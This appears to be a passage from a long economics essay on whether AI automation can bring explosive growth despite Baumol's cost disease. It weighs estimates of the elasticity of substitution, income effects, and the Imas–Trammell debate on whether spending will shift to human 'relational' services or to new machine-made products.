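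Even under this formula, public services become more expensive relative to other goods as automation spreads, if wages rise. Because they use more labor to begin with, their relative cost would rise even if automation advanced equally in the public and private sectors. The effect is small when automation is modest. In the main scenario, machines take over another 5% of tasks in the private sector and 2.5% in public services, and output grows 12%. The rising relative cost of public services then adds less than 0.1% of total output to government deficits.

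Explosive growth would require much more output from a service that stayed human. If a fixed number of doctors treated 30% more patients every year, each patient's time with a doctor would have to fall by 23% a year. After ten years, a 20-minute consultation would last about a minute and a half. By then most patients would be getting nearly all their care from machines, even if they had preferred human doctors at the start.

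## Whether cheaper automated goods draw spending away from slow services

Even if machines never take over any part of a therapy session and no client will accept a machine therapist, therapy could stop holding back total growth once its share of spending is small enough. Automation makes other things much cheaper, and people usually buy more of whatever gets cheaper. If they buy enough more, automated goods will account for most spending, and total growth will approach the growth rate of the automated sector.

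But people can buy more of a good and still spend less on it. Whether they do depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution.

### From relative prices to spending shares

When a slow service becomes p times as expensive relative to fast goods, people buy p^(−σ) times as much of it relative to those goods. Spending is price times quantity, so the ratio of spending on the service to spending on the goods changes by a factor of

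p × p^(−σ) = p^(1−σ)

Suppose the good and the service start with equal shares of spending, and the service then becomes ten times as expensive relative to the good. At σ = 0.5, the ratio of spending on the service to spending on the good rises to 10^0.5, or about 3.2, so the service gets 76% of spending. At σ = 2, the ratio falls to 10^(−1), or 0.1, and the service gets 9%. The last column of the table shows total growth after a hundredfold change, if productivity grows 30% a year in the fast sector and 1% in the slow one.

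| σ | Slow service's share after a tenfold rise in its relative price | After a hundredfold rise | Total growth after the hundredfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 76% | 91% | 3.6% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 15.5% |
| 2 | 9% | 1% | 29.7% |

With productivity growing at these rates, the relative price would rise tenfold in about nine years and a hundredfold in about eighteen.

The reply therefore holds only if σ is above 1. At exactly 1, the Baumol constraint neither tightens nor loosens, and growth stays at about half the explosive rate.

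Narayanan and Pace (2025), in *Will Neural Scaling Laws Activate Jevons’ Paradox in AI Labor Markets?*, apply the same rule to a choice between AI and human versions of a product. If σ is below 1, AI cannot capture the market however cheap it gets, and each price cut reduces its share of revenue. However, they assume that σ rises as AI improves, because a better AI is a closer substitute for a person. With the rough values they suggest, σ would start at zero, gain about 0.05 a year and pass 1 after some twenty years. That date means very little, because they take the key number from the rate at which language models' errors fall as computing grows, which has no known connection to what buyers will accept. But they are probably right that σ can change, and this makes estimates from the past a less useful guide.

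### What US data imply about σ

*Structural Change within the Services Sector and the Future of Cost Disease* (Duernecker, Herrendorf and Valentinyi, 2022) divides the US economy into goods, services with fast productivity growth and services with slow productivity growth. The fast services include telecommunications and wholesale and retail trade, while the slow ones include hospitals, education, legal services and restaurants. Between 1947 and 2019, labor productivity grew 2.05% a year in goods, 2.35% in fast services and 0.33% in slow services.

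They estimate σ between goods and services as a whole at 0.27 from national data and at 0.46 to 0.61 from a survey of household spending. Both estimates are well below 1, so cheaper goods have pushed spending toward services. The goods sector shrank from 45% of US output in 1947 to 20% in 2019. The reply looks wrong for physical products, because cheaper cars and washing machines have left people with more money for doctors and schools.

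Within services, the same researchers find the opposite. They estimate σ between fast and slow services at 1.03 in the national data and at 1.23 to 1.51 in the household survey. Their reasoning rests partly on a change around 1970. Until then, slow services became more expensive relative to fast ones and took a growing share of service spending. Afterward, their relative price rose faster, but their share leveled off. If the two had been complements, the faster price rise should have made the share grow faster. Duernecker and colleagues conclude that rising incomes drew people toward slow services while rising prices drove them away, and that the two effects roughly balanced after 1970.

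This makes them fairly optimistic about the future. They calculate that the shift of activity between industries took 0.24 percentage points a year off total factor productivity growth from 1949 to 2019. When they run their model forward to 2089, labor productivity growth slows by at most another 0.1 points between the first twenty years and the last twenty. Even if slow services stopped improving, labor productivity growth would fall only from 0.73% to 0.65%. The slowdown is small because the goods sector is already so small that it can't shrink much further, and because slow services keep about 60% of service output, close to their share in 1947.

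Baumol feared that growth would sink toward zero, and these results are good evidence against that. They are much weaker evidence for explosive growth, because slow services still hold growth down even if their share of spending stays the same. The table shows how much, starting with goods at 20% of spending, fast services at 32% and slow services at 48%, roughly in line with these figures. It assumes that goods and fast services become a hundred times cheaper relative to slow services. It applies the spending rule first within services and then between services and goods, and leaves out any effect of rising incomes.

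| σ between goods and services | σ between fast and slow services | Slow services' share of spending | Total growth, with productivity growing 30% and 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27 (national data) | 1.03 (national data) | 55% | 14% |
| 0.61 (household survey) | 1.23 (household survey) | 31% | 21% |
| 0.46 (household survey, with controls for region and date) | 1.51 (same) | 11% | 27% |
| 0.5 (for comparison) | 0.5 (for comparison) | 90% | 4% |

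The estimates in the first three rows all come from one study of one country, and they imply growth rates that differ by a factor of two. The differences hardly matter for forecasts of ordinary growth, so Duernecker and colleagues can call their conclusion robust. They also report that a model with σ fixed at exactly 1 within services fits the national data almost as well.

The result also depends on how services are grouped. As a check, Duernecker and colleagues split services into six categories, such as transport, business services and government services. The parameters that govern substitution were then all between 0 and 1, the range usually associated with complements. Their projection barely changed, with productivity growth falling from 0.87% to 0.73%. But if prices changed a hundredfold, the choice of grouping would determine whether the third or fourth row of the table applies.

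*Structural Change at a Disaggregated Level* (Sen, 2024) divides services differently, counting professional and administrative services as slow. On that division, slow services rose from 37.5% of US consumption in 1947 to 57% in 2020, while fast services rose only from 26% to 29%. Sen's model implies that slow services will eventually take over consumption, as Baumol originally predicted. Duernecker and Sanchez-Martinez (2021) expect the drag on productivity to fade quickly in the US but not in Europe, where some slow services have expanded a great deal.

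### Software in place of machines and buildings

The clearest shift of spending toward what was getting cheaper has been in business investment. In *Structural Change in Production Networks and Economic Growth*, Gaggl, Gorry and vom Lehn (2026) divide US spending since 1947 into consumption, investment and intermediates, which are the materials and services that firms use up in production, such as steel or financial services. Services gained share from goods in all three. They became more expensive relative to goods in consumption and intermediates, as one would expect if the two are complements, but cheaper in investment.

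In investment, however, services became cheaper relative to goods. Investment services are mainly software and research and development, while investment goods are mainly machinery, vehicles and buildings. As the relative price of services fell, firms devoted a growing share of their investment to them, which implies a σ above 1. Gaggl and colleagues estimate σ at 1.8 to 4.1 for investment, depending on the sector doing the investing, compared with 0.28 for consumption and 0 to 0.52 for intermediates.

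Earlier studies had concluded that goods and services were complements in investment too. They used a single price for all services, even though only about 5% of service industries' output is investment. The industry that writes much of the software also includes lawyers and veterinarians, whose rising fees hid the falling price of software. Sen builds the prices differently, from data on individual industries, and also finds that services replaced goods in investment as services became cheaper.

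Gaggl and colleagues calculate that without this shift, growth in US output per worker since 2000 would have been about 20% lower. They also project that if productivity in each sector keeps improving at its average pace from 2010 to 2020, growth in output per worker will rise from 0.66% in 2032 to 0.87% in 2070, because the gains from investment more than offset the Baumol drag in consumption and intermediates. If σ in investment were 1 or 0, as economists have often assumed, growth would be lower and would decline.

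An increase of 0.2 percentage points over 38 years is far from explosive, but the mechanism matters for AI because it would get stronger if software improved faster. Firms would spend a larger share of their budgets on software, so its progress would carry more weight in total investment. AI is itself a kind of software, and AI that can do research would also make research, the other main investment service, cheaper.

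However, investment is only about a fifth of US output. If investment grew 30% a year and consumption 1%, total growth would be 6.8%. More investment would eventually increase consumption too, but mostly of things that software and machines help to make. A therapist, for example, would still see one client at a time, even with excellent software. Part of the high σ may also reflect programs written for purposes that did not exist in 1947, rather than software replacing machines at a given job. Software also cannot replace some kinds of investment, such as the chips, buildings and power lines an AI company needs to run more models, however cheap its software becomes.

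### Spending more on services because of higher incomes

The calculations so far ignore the fact that richer people buy a different mix of things. To allow for this, let real consumption grow by a factor of c. The ratio of spending on slow services to spending on fast products then changes by a factor of

p^(1−σ) × c^e

where e measures how strongly rising incomes favor slow services. The first term is the price effect and the second is the income effect. If e is positive, the share of a slow service can rise even when people can easily replace it.

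In the earlier example with σ = 2, the service became ten times as expensive and its share fell from 50% to 9%. The highest value of e that Duernecker and colleagues find within services is 0.59. With that value, if real consumption also grew tenfold, the share would fall only to 28%. If e were 1, the effects of the higher price and higher consumption would cancel, and the share would stay at 50%.

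*Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects* (Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, 2020) estimates how much income effects and price effects each contributed to the historical shift from farming to manufacturing and then to services. It uses postwar data from 39 countries and household surveys from the US and India. In its model, income effects account for over 73% of the predicted movement of employment between sectors within countries. An earlier study by Timo Boppart found that income and prices played roughly equal roles. Comin and colleagues attribute much of the difference to assumptions in earlier models, some of which forced income effects to fade as people got richer. They find no sign of this fading in their data.

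Because of income effects, the sector that comes to dominate the economy need not be the one with the slowest productivity growth, even when σ is below 1. Under the long-run formula that Comin and colleagues derive, a service whose productivity grows 1.5% a year can crowd out one whose productivity grows 1% if demand for the first rises enough as people get richer.

The main reason to believe in a strong income effect is that people bought more services relative to goods even as services became relatively more expensive. A price effect alone cannot produce this, since the elasticity of substitution, σ, is never negative. For consumption, Sen attributes the extra quantity mostly to fast services such as retail and telecommunications, and the higher prices to slow ones. Once Sen separates the two, prices account for the whole shift within consumption, with no income effect.

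Household surveys, which compare richer and poorer households during the same period, suggest that Sen's account is incomplete. In the survey that Duernecker and colleagues use, households with 10% higher incomes spend about 8% more on goods, about 11% more on slow services and nearly 11% more on fast services. Higher income therefore shifts spending toward services in general, largely regardless of how slowly they improve.

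Automating services weakens the case for applying the historical income effect to AI. If richer people want more medical care, and machines come to provide most of it, the income effect will increase the share of spending that goes to a sector with fast productivity growth. The income effect supports the Baumol constraint only if richer people want more of the services whose productivity still grows slowly.

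Imas argues that even if automation advanced equally in every sector, richer people would shift their spending toward services in which human involvement is part of the value. In 2022, the richest fifth of US households spent 4.3 times as much in total as the poorest fifth, and the gap was much wider for eating out, entertainment and education. But nearly every restaurant and school employs people, so these figures don't show whether customers were paying for the waiter or for the food. Imas also cites research by Joachim Hubmer, who found that richer households spend relatively more on products that take a lot of labor to make. This doesn't show that they value the human involvement either, since a product can need a lot of labor simply because nobody has automated it yet.

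Duernecker and colleagues prove that the income effect has a limit, however strong it is, when σ within services is above 1. If services that barely improve took nearly all spending, incomes would barely grow, and the income effect would lose its force. The relative price of those services would keep rising, so buyers would shift away from them again. Slow services can therefore dominate permanently only if their own productivity grows faster than some positive threshold. This rules out growth falling to zero, but the proof holds whether the threshold is 0.5% or 10%. The adjustment can also take a very long time. In their simulation, both kinds of service still have substantial shares after several hundred years.

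### From threefold price changes to hundredfold ones

All these estimates come from modest price changes. Between 1947 and 2019, US services less than doubled in price relative to goods, and slow services less than tripled relative to fast ones. The relative prices that Gaggl and colleagues use also moved by less than a factor of three. A hundredfold change in relative prices would require more than four triplings in a row. At a productivity gap of 2% a year, roughly the past gap between fast and slow services, that would take more than 230 years.

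Even within the historical range, σ is hard to estimate. Incomes and the relative price of slow services rose together for decades, so a strong price effect offset by a strong income effect would have produced much the same spending pattern as two weak effects. During an AI boom, relative prices could change far more than real incomes if the price of automated products collapsed while slow services still took most of people's budgets. The size of the price effect alone would then matter a great deal.

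The price data may also be wrong. If hospitals and schools have improved in ways that statisticians miss, their services have not become as expensive as the data suggest. When Duernecker and colleagues assume that unrecorded quality improvement accounts for half of the measured difference in price growth between slow and fast services, their projection of productivity growth rises from 0.78% to 1.05% a year.

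A few products have become more than a hundred times cheaper. Computing is the clearest example, and its falling share of income points to a σ below 1. But computing is a single input with its own history, so it is weak evidence of whether people would give up live music for something cheaper.

The formula's assumption of a constant σ becomes riskier as the price change gets larger. Suppose fast goods have half of all spending and two slow services have a quarter each. Measured against the fast goods, σ is 2 for the first service, perhaps restaurant meals, and 0.5 for the second, perhaps childcare. If both services triple in relative price, people spend less on restaurant meals and more on childcare, and the two services' combined share of spending barely changes, from 50% to 51%. An economist looking only at the total would conclude that σ is about 1 and wrongly expect the slow services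 to keep about half of spending after a hundredfold rise.

In fact, slow services would account for 83% of spending, nearly all of it on childcare. With productivity growing 30% a year in the fast sector and 1% in the slow one, total growth would be about 6% instead of 15.5%. Spending on the services that people can easily give up shrinks early, so total growth depends more and more on the ones they can't give up. An estimate of σ close to 1 for slow services as a group is therefore compatible with a severe Baumol constraint later on, unless someone finds a good substitute for the remaining services.

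## Whether new products displace human services

How easily people can replace a service depends partly on which other products exist. In 1890, a family that found the theater too expensive could go less often or stay at home. By 1930, it could go to the movies instead. Film had raised σ, the elasticity of substitution between live performance and things that were getting cheaper, even though stage actors had not become more productive and the family's tastes may not have changed.

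Such a change can greatly affect growth. Suppose a human service starts with half of all spending, σ is 0.5, and productivity grows 30% a year in the fast sector and 1% in the slow one. After the service's relative price has risen tenfold, it accounts for 76% of spending, and total growth is about 8%. Someone then invents a product that meets the same want, which raises σ to 2. After another tenfold price rise, the service accounts for 24% of spending, and total growth is 23%.

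Baumol conceded in 1967 that the mass media had created "a new set of products that are close substitutes for live performance". He mentioned this only to show that the line between his two sectors was not sharp, and left it out of his model. His conclusion that growth would sink toward zero assumes that people keep buying the two sectors' output in fixed proportions, which is unlikely once a close substitute exists. In *Beware arguments from cost disease*, Coey (2025) finds it ironic that the string quartet is a standard example of a service with slow productivity growth, since the past 150 years have brought pretty good substitutes for it.

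### What films and appliances replaced

Film made entertainment more productive by spreading each performance over a larger audience. If 20 performers play to 1,000 people a night, each spectator's evening takes a fiftieth of one performer's evening. A film that keeps 200 people busy for 50 days takes 10,000 days of work, but if ten million people see it, each viewer accounts for a thousandth of a day, one-twentieth as much as at the live show. Watching a film doesn't use it up, so if another ten million people see it, the work per viewer halves.

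Bakker (2012), in *How Motion Pictures Industrialized Entertainment*, calculates that productivity grew faster in entertainment than in any manufacturing industry between 1900 and 1938. Yet film added much less to total growth than steam or railways had. This is consistent with the share-weighted formula. If entertainment took 3% of spending, growth of 10% a year in its output would add only 0.3 percentage points to total growth. To lift the Baumol constraint, inventors would have to find substitutes for services that take a much larger share of spending.

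The change also took time. Bakker finds in *The Evolution of Entertainment Consumption and the Emergence of Cinema, 1890-1940* that the film industry took off in Britain, France and the US at least twelve years after cinema was invented. He infers that technology was not the main cause of the takeoff. Demand for spectator entertainment was growing quickly in all three countries, and the quantity people consumed rose far more than their spending.

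Television then displaced many live entertainers, as film had displaced stage actors. Koenig (2023), in *Technical Change and Superstar Effects*, found that the launch of a local television station in the US multiplied the audiences of top entertainers nearly fourfold and raised the top 1%'s share of entertainers' income by 50%. Employment and incomes fell sharply among entertainers below the stars. Baumol, in *The Arts in the “New Economy”*, listed a contraction of secondary performance venues among the problems that the mass media had contributed to.

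Film and television still used human performers, and many viewers cared a great deal about which performers they watched. So even a service that buyers value because a person provides it can escape the Baumol constraint, if one person can provide it to millions at once. A nurse's attention can't be shared this way, because the attention one patient gets is unavailable to others.

Even without recording, a new product can need fewer people than the one it replaces. *Is Rock 'n' Roll a Symptom of Baumol's Disease?* suggests that rising labor costs were one reason rock 'n' roll replaced big-band swing in the 1950s. If a four-piece group with amplifiers fills the same dance hall as a fifteen-piece band, each musician entertains almost four times as many dancers. But this gain happens only once, like the savings from automating support work, because a group can't keep shrinking.

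Household appliances replaced servants less directly. Washing machines made washing easy enough for families to do themselves, though someone still had to gather the laundry, iron it and put it away. Some paid work therefore became unpaid work, which GDP does not count. Better-paid jobs elsewhere had also made servants expensive, so appliances explain only part of the decline in domestic service. Baumol expected something similar in the arts and crafts, with amateurs taking over more of the acting, orchestral playing and woodworking as professionals became too expensive, and he worried about the quality.

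Some inventions remove the need for a service. Tuberculosis patients used to spend months or years in sanatoriums, where staff fed and nursed them. Effective drugs arrived in the 1940s and 1950s, and most sanatoriums eventually closed or found other uses. Patients had wanted the care in order to get well, and the drugs could cure them without anyone automating nursing.

These are all successes, however, so they aren't evidence of how often inventors succeed. Haircuts and primary schools still take about as much human time per customer as they did a century ago.

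### The reward for inventing a substitute

The more people spend on a service whose productivity grows slowly, the more an inventor can earn by drawing some of that spending to a new product. Jaravel (2017), in *Unequal gains from product innovations*, tested the general idea using changes in demand caused by shifts in the age and income distributions. When demand for a kind of product rose relative to others, more new products of that kind appeared, and the resulting competition held down the prices of existing ones. Product variety also grew faster for richer households in US data going back to 1953.

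This is good evidence that spending attracts new products, but it doesn't show that those products need less labor. Some new products, such as gyms that offer personal trainers, depend on human labor.

Trammell's essay *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (Forethought, 2026) illustrates the same incentive with soft drinks. Coca-Cola Original made up more than half of US soda sales in 1940 but makes up less than 20% today. The company could limit supply to maximize its profit, which workers as a whole cannot do. But if Coke had remained the only good cola while people's soda budgets grew, its markup would have kept rising, and so would the reward for developing an alternative. Trammell argues that few products in limited supply keep a large share of spending for long, because with enough effort someone usually finds a substitute.

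Trammell accepts that labor has been the main exception to his rule. Nothing yet invented substitutes for a nurse as closely as another cola substitutes for Coke. He attributes this to the lack of any machine with a person's mind and hands. Once such machines exist, the only advantage left to human services would be that a human provides them. He thinks this would protect them only weakly, much as coming from Champagne protects champagne, although he grants that people already pay more to watch humans play chess than to watch computers play.

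### Why performers did not take over the economy

Trammell also explains why one might expect human services to end up with nearly all spending. He describes people's satisfaction u with a formula of this form:

u = N·(1 − e^(−K/N)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Machine-made goods can provide only a limited amount of satisfaction, however many people have. As people approach this limit, more goods become almost worthless to them, while another human service, such as a song, is worth as much as ever. Invention can raise the limit, because a car or a smartphone does things that no number of horses can do.

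The table shows the share of spending that goes to human services as machine-made goods become more plentiful. It uses the formula with N and K both starting at 10 and L fixed at 1.

| Machine-made goods per person, relative to the start | No new products (N fixed) | Ceiling rises with the square root of K | Ceiling rises in proportion to K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| 3 | 20% | 6% | 3% |
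| 10 | 99% | 8% | 1% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 89% | 0.1% |

Without new products, a tenfold increase in goods is enough for human services to dominate the economy, and growth nearly stops. If invention keeps pace with production, the share of human services falls toward zero. If invention lags behind production (the middle column), human services can keep a small share through a tenfold increase in goods and still make up nearly the whole economy after a hundredfold one, so past experience may be a poor guide.

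Trammell thinks history looks like the last column. Economists in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that singers would eventually receive all spending, since people would tire of ever more horses, cheese and yurts. A thousand years later, nearly all spending still goes to things other than song. In the US, arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1% of GDP, and wages in that sector make up less than 0.6%. The rich have always spent more than the poor on human performers, and Trammell estimates that people are now hundreds of times richer than in the Dark Ages, but the extra money went to new products.

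New products can lose their share of spending too. The economist Diane Coyle, in *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026), points out that electricity generation is only about 2% of UK GDP and printing 0.5%, although the economy could not function without them. A worker needed three hours to earn an hour of good reading light in the mid-nineteenth century and less than half a second by the late twentieth. People spend little on a product once it gets this cheap, so inventors have to keep supplying new ones. Coyle predicts that value will shift toward human relationships rather than new products. Her figures show why spending has to go somewhere else, but they fit Trammell's prediction as well as her own.

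### Imas's wider category

Imas thinks the right test is the "relational sector" rather than performers. This sector includes education, care, hospitality, therapy and many local services, in which the person who provides the service is part of its value. In the US, these activities employ nearly 50 million people, roughly three in ten workers. Imas accepts that machines may take over many of their tasks and that labor's share of total income may fall. But he argues that the human part of these jobs will become the main thing customers pay for and will remain a substantial part of the economy.

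Imas also reads the decline of artisans differently. A machine-made shirt or chair met the basic need at a tiny fraction of the old cost, and most households were too poor to pay extra for a craftsman's work. We can't infer from their choice what people will want once chairs cost almost nothing. He therefore looks at today's rich, who can already buy almost any automated product and still spend a great deal on handmade clothes, art and personally prepared food.

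Trammell replies, in a comment below Imas's essay, that today's rich can choose only among existing products. They may buy human services because nobody has yet invented what they would rather have. He compares an American who earns $40,000 in 2026 with someone in medieval England who had 40 times the average income. The medieval household's spending on musicians and servants would be a poor guide to what the American buys. Similarly, the middle class of the future could be richer than today's billionaires and still spend a smaller share on human services.

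Imas replies that the comparison fails because the medieval rich had no automated alternatives to reject, whereas today's rich do. He expects many future products to be relational too. By the end of the exchange, he and Trammell largely agree that the question is whether new machine-made products will outweigh the pull toward human services as people get richer, but they disagree about the answer. Trammell concedes that if medicine or a cup of coffee is partly a relational good, the relational share of spending may have risen over time, unlike the share of performers.

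Both sides pick evidence that suits them. Performers are too narrow a category, because people also want humans for work that isn't a performance, such as nursing. But the 50 million jobs include a lot of work that customers would happily leave to machines, so that category is too broad. If customers insisted on human contact for a fifth of this work, that would come to about 6% of US employment. Nobody has measured that fraction over time, and doing so would provide better evidence than either side's examples.

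The medieval comparison is also weak evidence about services people buy because a person provides them. A lord kept servants to carry water and tend fires, and probably would have been glad of plumbing. The disappearance of such servants shows that people abandon human labor when a product does the job better. Cinema in the 1930s is a closer test, since audiences could choose between a film and a live show. Bakker finds that income affected demand for cinema differently in Europe and the US. Richer people in Europe bought less of it, while in the US it was a luxury on which richer people spent a larger share of their budgets.

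### What Hubmer's household data show

Imas and Trammell both cite Hubmer's *The Race Between Preferences and Technology* (2018), which combines spending records from 91,894 US households with data on how several hundred goods and services are produced. Hubmer calculated the share of each household's spending that ultimately pays for labor, including suppliers' labor. That share was 6 to 8 percentage points higher at the 90th percentile of income than at the 10th.

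Labor's share of national income fell by 5.3 points between 1982 and 2007, although growth should raise it if richer households buy more labor-intensive products. Hubmer attributes the fall to cheaper equipment, including software, whose price dropped 6.3% a year relative to consumer goods, or about four-fifths in total. Labor's share fell most in goods whose production used the most equipment. Hubmer infers that firms replace labor with capital easily enough for the elasticity of substitution between them to exceed 1, contrary to most studies. Before the 1980s, equipment prices fell more slowly, and the shift in demand toward labor-intensive products was strong enough to offset their effect on labor's share.

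Imas takes these results as confirmation that growth shifts spending toward human work, even if technology lowers labor's total share. Trammell notes that technology's effect has been the larger of the two. He adds that the varieties within each of Hubmer's product categories change over time, and that the newer ones must on average have needed less labor than those they replaced.

Hubmer also found that households with the same real income spent a smaller fraction on labor in later decades. Someone in the 1980s who used the spending of richer households to predict that of a future middle class would therefore have overestimated the fraction going to labor, and predictions based on today's rich could make the same error. This only partly supports Trammell, because Hubmer attributes the change mainly to a falling labor share within each category. He also can't tell from his data whether this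 came from new products or from old ones that firms had learned to make with fewer people.

### Competition for people's time

New products can also displace human services by taking up the time people would have spent on those services. Trammell writes that he would pay not to watch most movies, including most of those he would somewhat enjoy, because of the time they take. In his formula for this effect, people spend no time on human services, even free ones, once an hour with a machine-made product is worth more to them than an hour with a person.

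This is too strong as a general prediction, because the formula makes every hour with a person equally valuable. The first hour of company in a week is probably worth far more than the twentieth. People might spend most evenings with excellent machine-made entertainment and still keep one for a live show.

New products can even increase demand for some human services. A babysitter gives a parent a free evening, so the babysitter becomes more valuable when the parent has better things to do with that evening. Competition for time therefore threatens concerts and guided tours much more than childcare, and parents who insist on a human babysitter might want more hours of care.

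### How much labor new products will need

For growth, drawing money away from existing human services is not enough. Suppose that human services take 60% of spending and grow 1% a year, while everything else grows 30%. Total growth is 12.6%. A new product then attracts a third of the money that people had spent on human services. If machines make the product and its output also grows 30% a year, total growth rises to 18.4%. If it needs as much human labor as the services it replaced, growth stays at 12.6%. Money could also go to things that need neither labor nor much production, such as access to unspoiled beaches, which would lower labor's share of income without raising growth. (Even products that machines make can slow measured growth if their output rises slowly.)

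According to one conjecture, new products have usually needed a lot of labor at first. Building special machinery for a product isn't worthwhile until its design is stable and enough people buy it. Craftsmen assembled the earliest cars largely by hand, and Ford's moving assembly line came in 1913, nearly three decades after Karl Benz patented his car. If this pattern is general, every wave of invention creates new slow activities while automation speeds up the old ones. Imas cites the finding that six in ten people today work in jobs that did not exist in 1940.

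Struck and Velic (2019), in *Automation, New Technology and Non-Homothetic Preferences*, offer a similar explanation for why labor still earns a substantial share of income after centuries of automation. In their model, demand keeps moving toward more sophisticated goods. Trammell's reading of Hubmer suggests the opposite for recent decades, because labor's share should not have fallen so easily if newer varieties needed more labor than older ones. Both could be right if new products used to be labor-intensive but have become less so as equipment and software improved.

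In a 2024 growth model by Benjamin Jones (not the Charles Jones who wrote about weak links) and Xiaojie Liu, machines progress by taking over more tasks and by getting better at the tasks they already do. When tasks are complements, better machines make automated tasks cheaper and reduce their share of spending, while further automation increases that share. The two effects can cancel out, leaving growth steady and labor's share of income constant.

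The usual spending rule gives a simple version of this balance. If machines do a fraction β of tasks, and an automated task costs q times as much as a human one, then

spending on machines ÷ spending on labor = β/(1 − β) × q^(1−σ)

Suppose the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is 0.5, machines do half of all tasks (β), and an automated task costs a quarter as much as a human one (q). Machines then receive a third of spending. If q falls to a sixteenth and β stays the same, their share drops to 20%. Raising β to two-thirds would bring it back to a third.

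Now suppose that invention adds a fifth more tasks. If people do all the new ones, β falls from 67% to 56%, and labor's share of spending rises from 67% to 76%. If machines do them from the start, β rises to 72%, and labor's share falls to 61%. The same amount of invention can therefore tighten or loosen the Baumol constraint, depending on whether people or machines do the new tasks. If machines eventually do every task, labor's share falls to zero in Jones and Liu's model and other standard ones, as Trammell's Forethought essay notes.

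Products invented with AI may well need less labor than earlier ones did. A general-purpose robot could make a new product without waiting for special machinery, and an AI that designs products could choose designs that robots can make. AI could also do the research, which is most of the work for software or a film. But robots improve more slowly than software, so for some years AI might invent physical products faster than robots become able to make and install them, and people would have to make and install them instead. Some new products will also be services meant to be done by people. Imas suggests experience designers and community curators as future occupations.

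The largest effect on care might come from products that prevent the need for it. A drug that prevented dementia would eliminate more caregiving than a robot that helped patients dress, and it would do so even if every family insisted on human caregivers. Drug factories also need few workers per dose. Childcare can't be reduced this way, because healthy two-year-olds need care too.

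## How growth could stay slow after everything is automated

New products can draw spending away from slow human services, but they can also become the next slow activities, even if machines make them. Trammell thinks full automation could cause this, because machines that can do everything people do will probably also make things that people never could, and some of those may be hard to produce in large quantities.

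### An economy with two goods

Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, works through an example with two goods. A person's satisfaction is

u = ln(x₁) + x₂

where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts of good 1 and good 2 that the person consumes. An extra unit of good 1 is worth 1/x₁, so it becomes less valuable the more of it people have. An extra unit of good 2 is always worth 1.

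At first only good 1 exists, and its output grows 2% a year. In year 0, when each person has one unit of it, a technological advance automates all production and makes good 2 possible. The two goods cost the same, and productivity in both grows 30% a year for the next 14 years. Since a second unit of good 1 would be worth less than a unit of good 2, people stay at one unit of good 1 and take all the extra output as good 2. By year 14 each person has about 66 units of good 2 (with growth compounded continuously), and good 1 accounts for 1/67 of spending.

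Then productivity in making good 1 starts to double every year, while productivity in making good 2 stops growing. Each time the price of good 1 halves, people buy twice as much of it, so its share of spending stays at 1/67. By the share-weighted formula, real GDP grows at

g = (1/67) × 100% + (66/67) × 0% ≈ 1.5%

| Period | Productivity growth in good 1 | Productivity growth in good 2 | Real GDP growth | Real GDP growth if nobody had invented good 2 |
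|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before year 0 | 2% | – | 2% | 2% |
| Years 0 to 14 | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| After year 14 | 100% | 0% | 1.5% | 100% |

After year 14, the economy with good 2 grows more slowly than it did before automation, but everyone in it is far better off. People without good 2 would have to double their consumption of good 1 every year for about 89 years after year 14 to be as well off as people with good 2 were in that year.

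This is different from the usual complaint that GDP statistics undercount new products. Statisticians can miss much of the benefit when a product first appears at a price far below what some people would have paid, as free software often does. Surveys of how much money people would want for giving up the product could in principle measure the missing benefit. In Trammell's example, statisticians miss no such benefit, because good 2 first appears at a price just high enough that nobody buys any.

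The example depends heavily on the assumption that the output of good 2 stops growing. Suppose instead that general-purpose robots make both goods, and that they also build more robots. Total growth is then roughly

g = k + Σ sᵢ·aᵢ

where k is the growth rate of the number of robots, sᵢ is the spending share of good i, and aᵢ is the growth of output per robot in making it. If robots multiply by 30% a year, the output of good 2 can grow 30% a year even if no robot ever gets better at making it. Spending on goods that never improve removes the second term but leaves the first.

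New goods would therefore bring growth down to today's pace only if more robots could not make much more of them. In an interview with Epoch AI, Trammell suggests a very advanced form of nanotechnology made in many sequential steps. But a long production process mainly delays the first batch, since robots could run many such processes side by side. A better candidate, which Trammell also mentions, is a product made by specialized machines that take a long time to copy. Trammell adds that people might equally shift their spending to products of machines that copy themselves unusually quickly, which would raise growth.

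New goods would also have to take about 90% of all spending, if everything else grew 30% a year.

### Why newer goods might improve more slowly

Trammell's second example is less extreme. Food output grows 5% a year. Then someone invents the string quartet, and quartet output grows 1% a year. People can get only so much satisfaction in a day from either one. As food becomes more plentiful, extra food becomes almost worthless and spending shifts to music. Real GDP growth falls from 5% toward 1%, even though people still have all the food they would have had without the quartets.

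This extends to a long series of inventions, in which the first good's output grows 5% a year, the second's 5/2%, the third's 5/3%, and so on. Each invention makes people better off but slows growth, which eventually falls to 0.5% a year after the tenth.

People in such a world might still consider real GDP a good guide to living standards. At any given time, countries with higher GDP could afford more of everything, and both GDP and living standards would rise from decade to decade. The same is true today. But it doesn't follow that the faster-growing of two possible futures is better.

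Trammell gives two reasons why later goods might improve more slowly. One is that research has to cover more products. A fixed number of researchers might raise productivity by 5% a year when they all work on one good. If they instead divide their time evenly among ten goods, and what they learn about one is useless for the others, each good improves by only 0.5% a year. The other is that firms often get better at making a product by making it, but they make little of it while it is new and expensive.

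Both reasons are weaker after full automation. The number of researchers would no longer be fixed, because robots could do research too. Research per product would shrink only if the variety of products grew faster than the robots' total research effort, which Trammell considers possible. Learning by making things can also improve a new product very quickly, because its makers start with so little experience. A factory that has built only ten units doubles its experience by building ten more. Trammell himself points out that semiconductors, a recent invention, have improved much faster than musical performances.

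New tasks within production can cause a similar problem. Jones and Tonetti remark that when tasks are complements, adding new ones could easily reduce output. Suppose their production formula has ten equally important tasks, each with the same number of workers, and σ between tasks is 0.3. If production comes to require an eleventh task and the same workers have to cover all eleven, output falls by about 13%. Jones and Tonetti avoid this problem by keeping the list of tasks fixed and treating inventions as new ways of doing old tasks, so a tractor is a new way to till the soil.

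The remark describes a property of the formula rather than an observation. A firm would not normally add a task that reduced its output unless the law required the task or it came with a machine that saved more work than it created. Computer repair, for example, came with computers.

### Old books and new books

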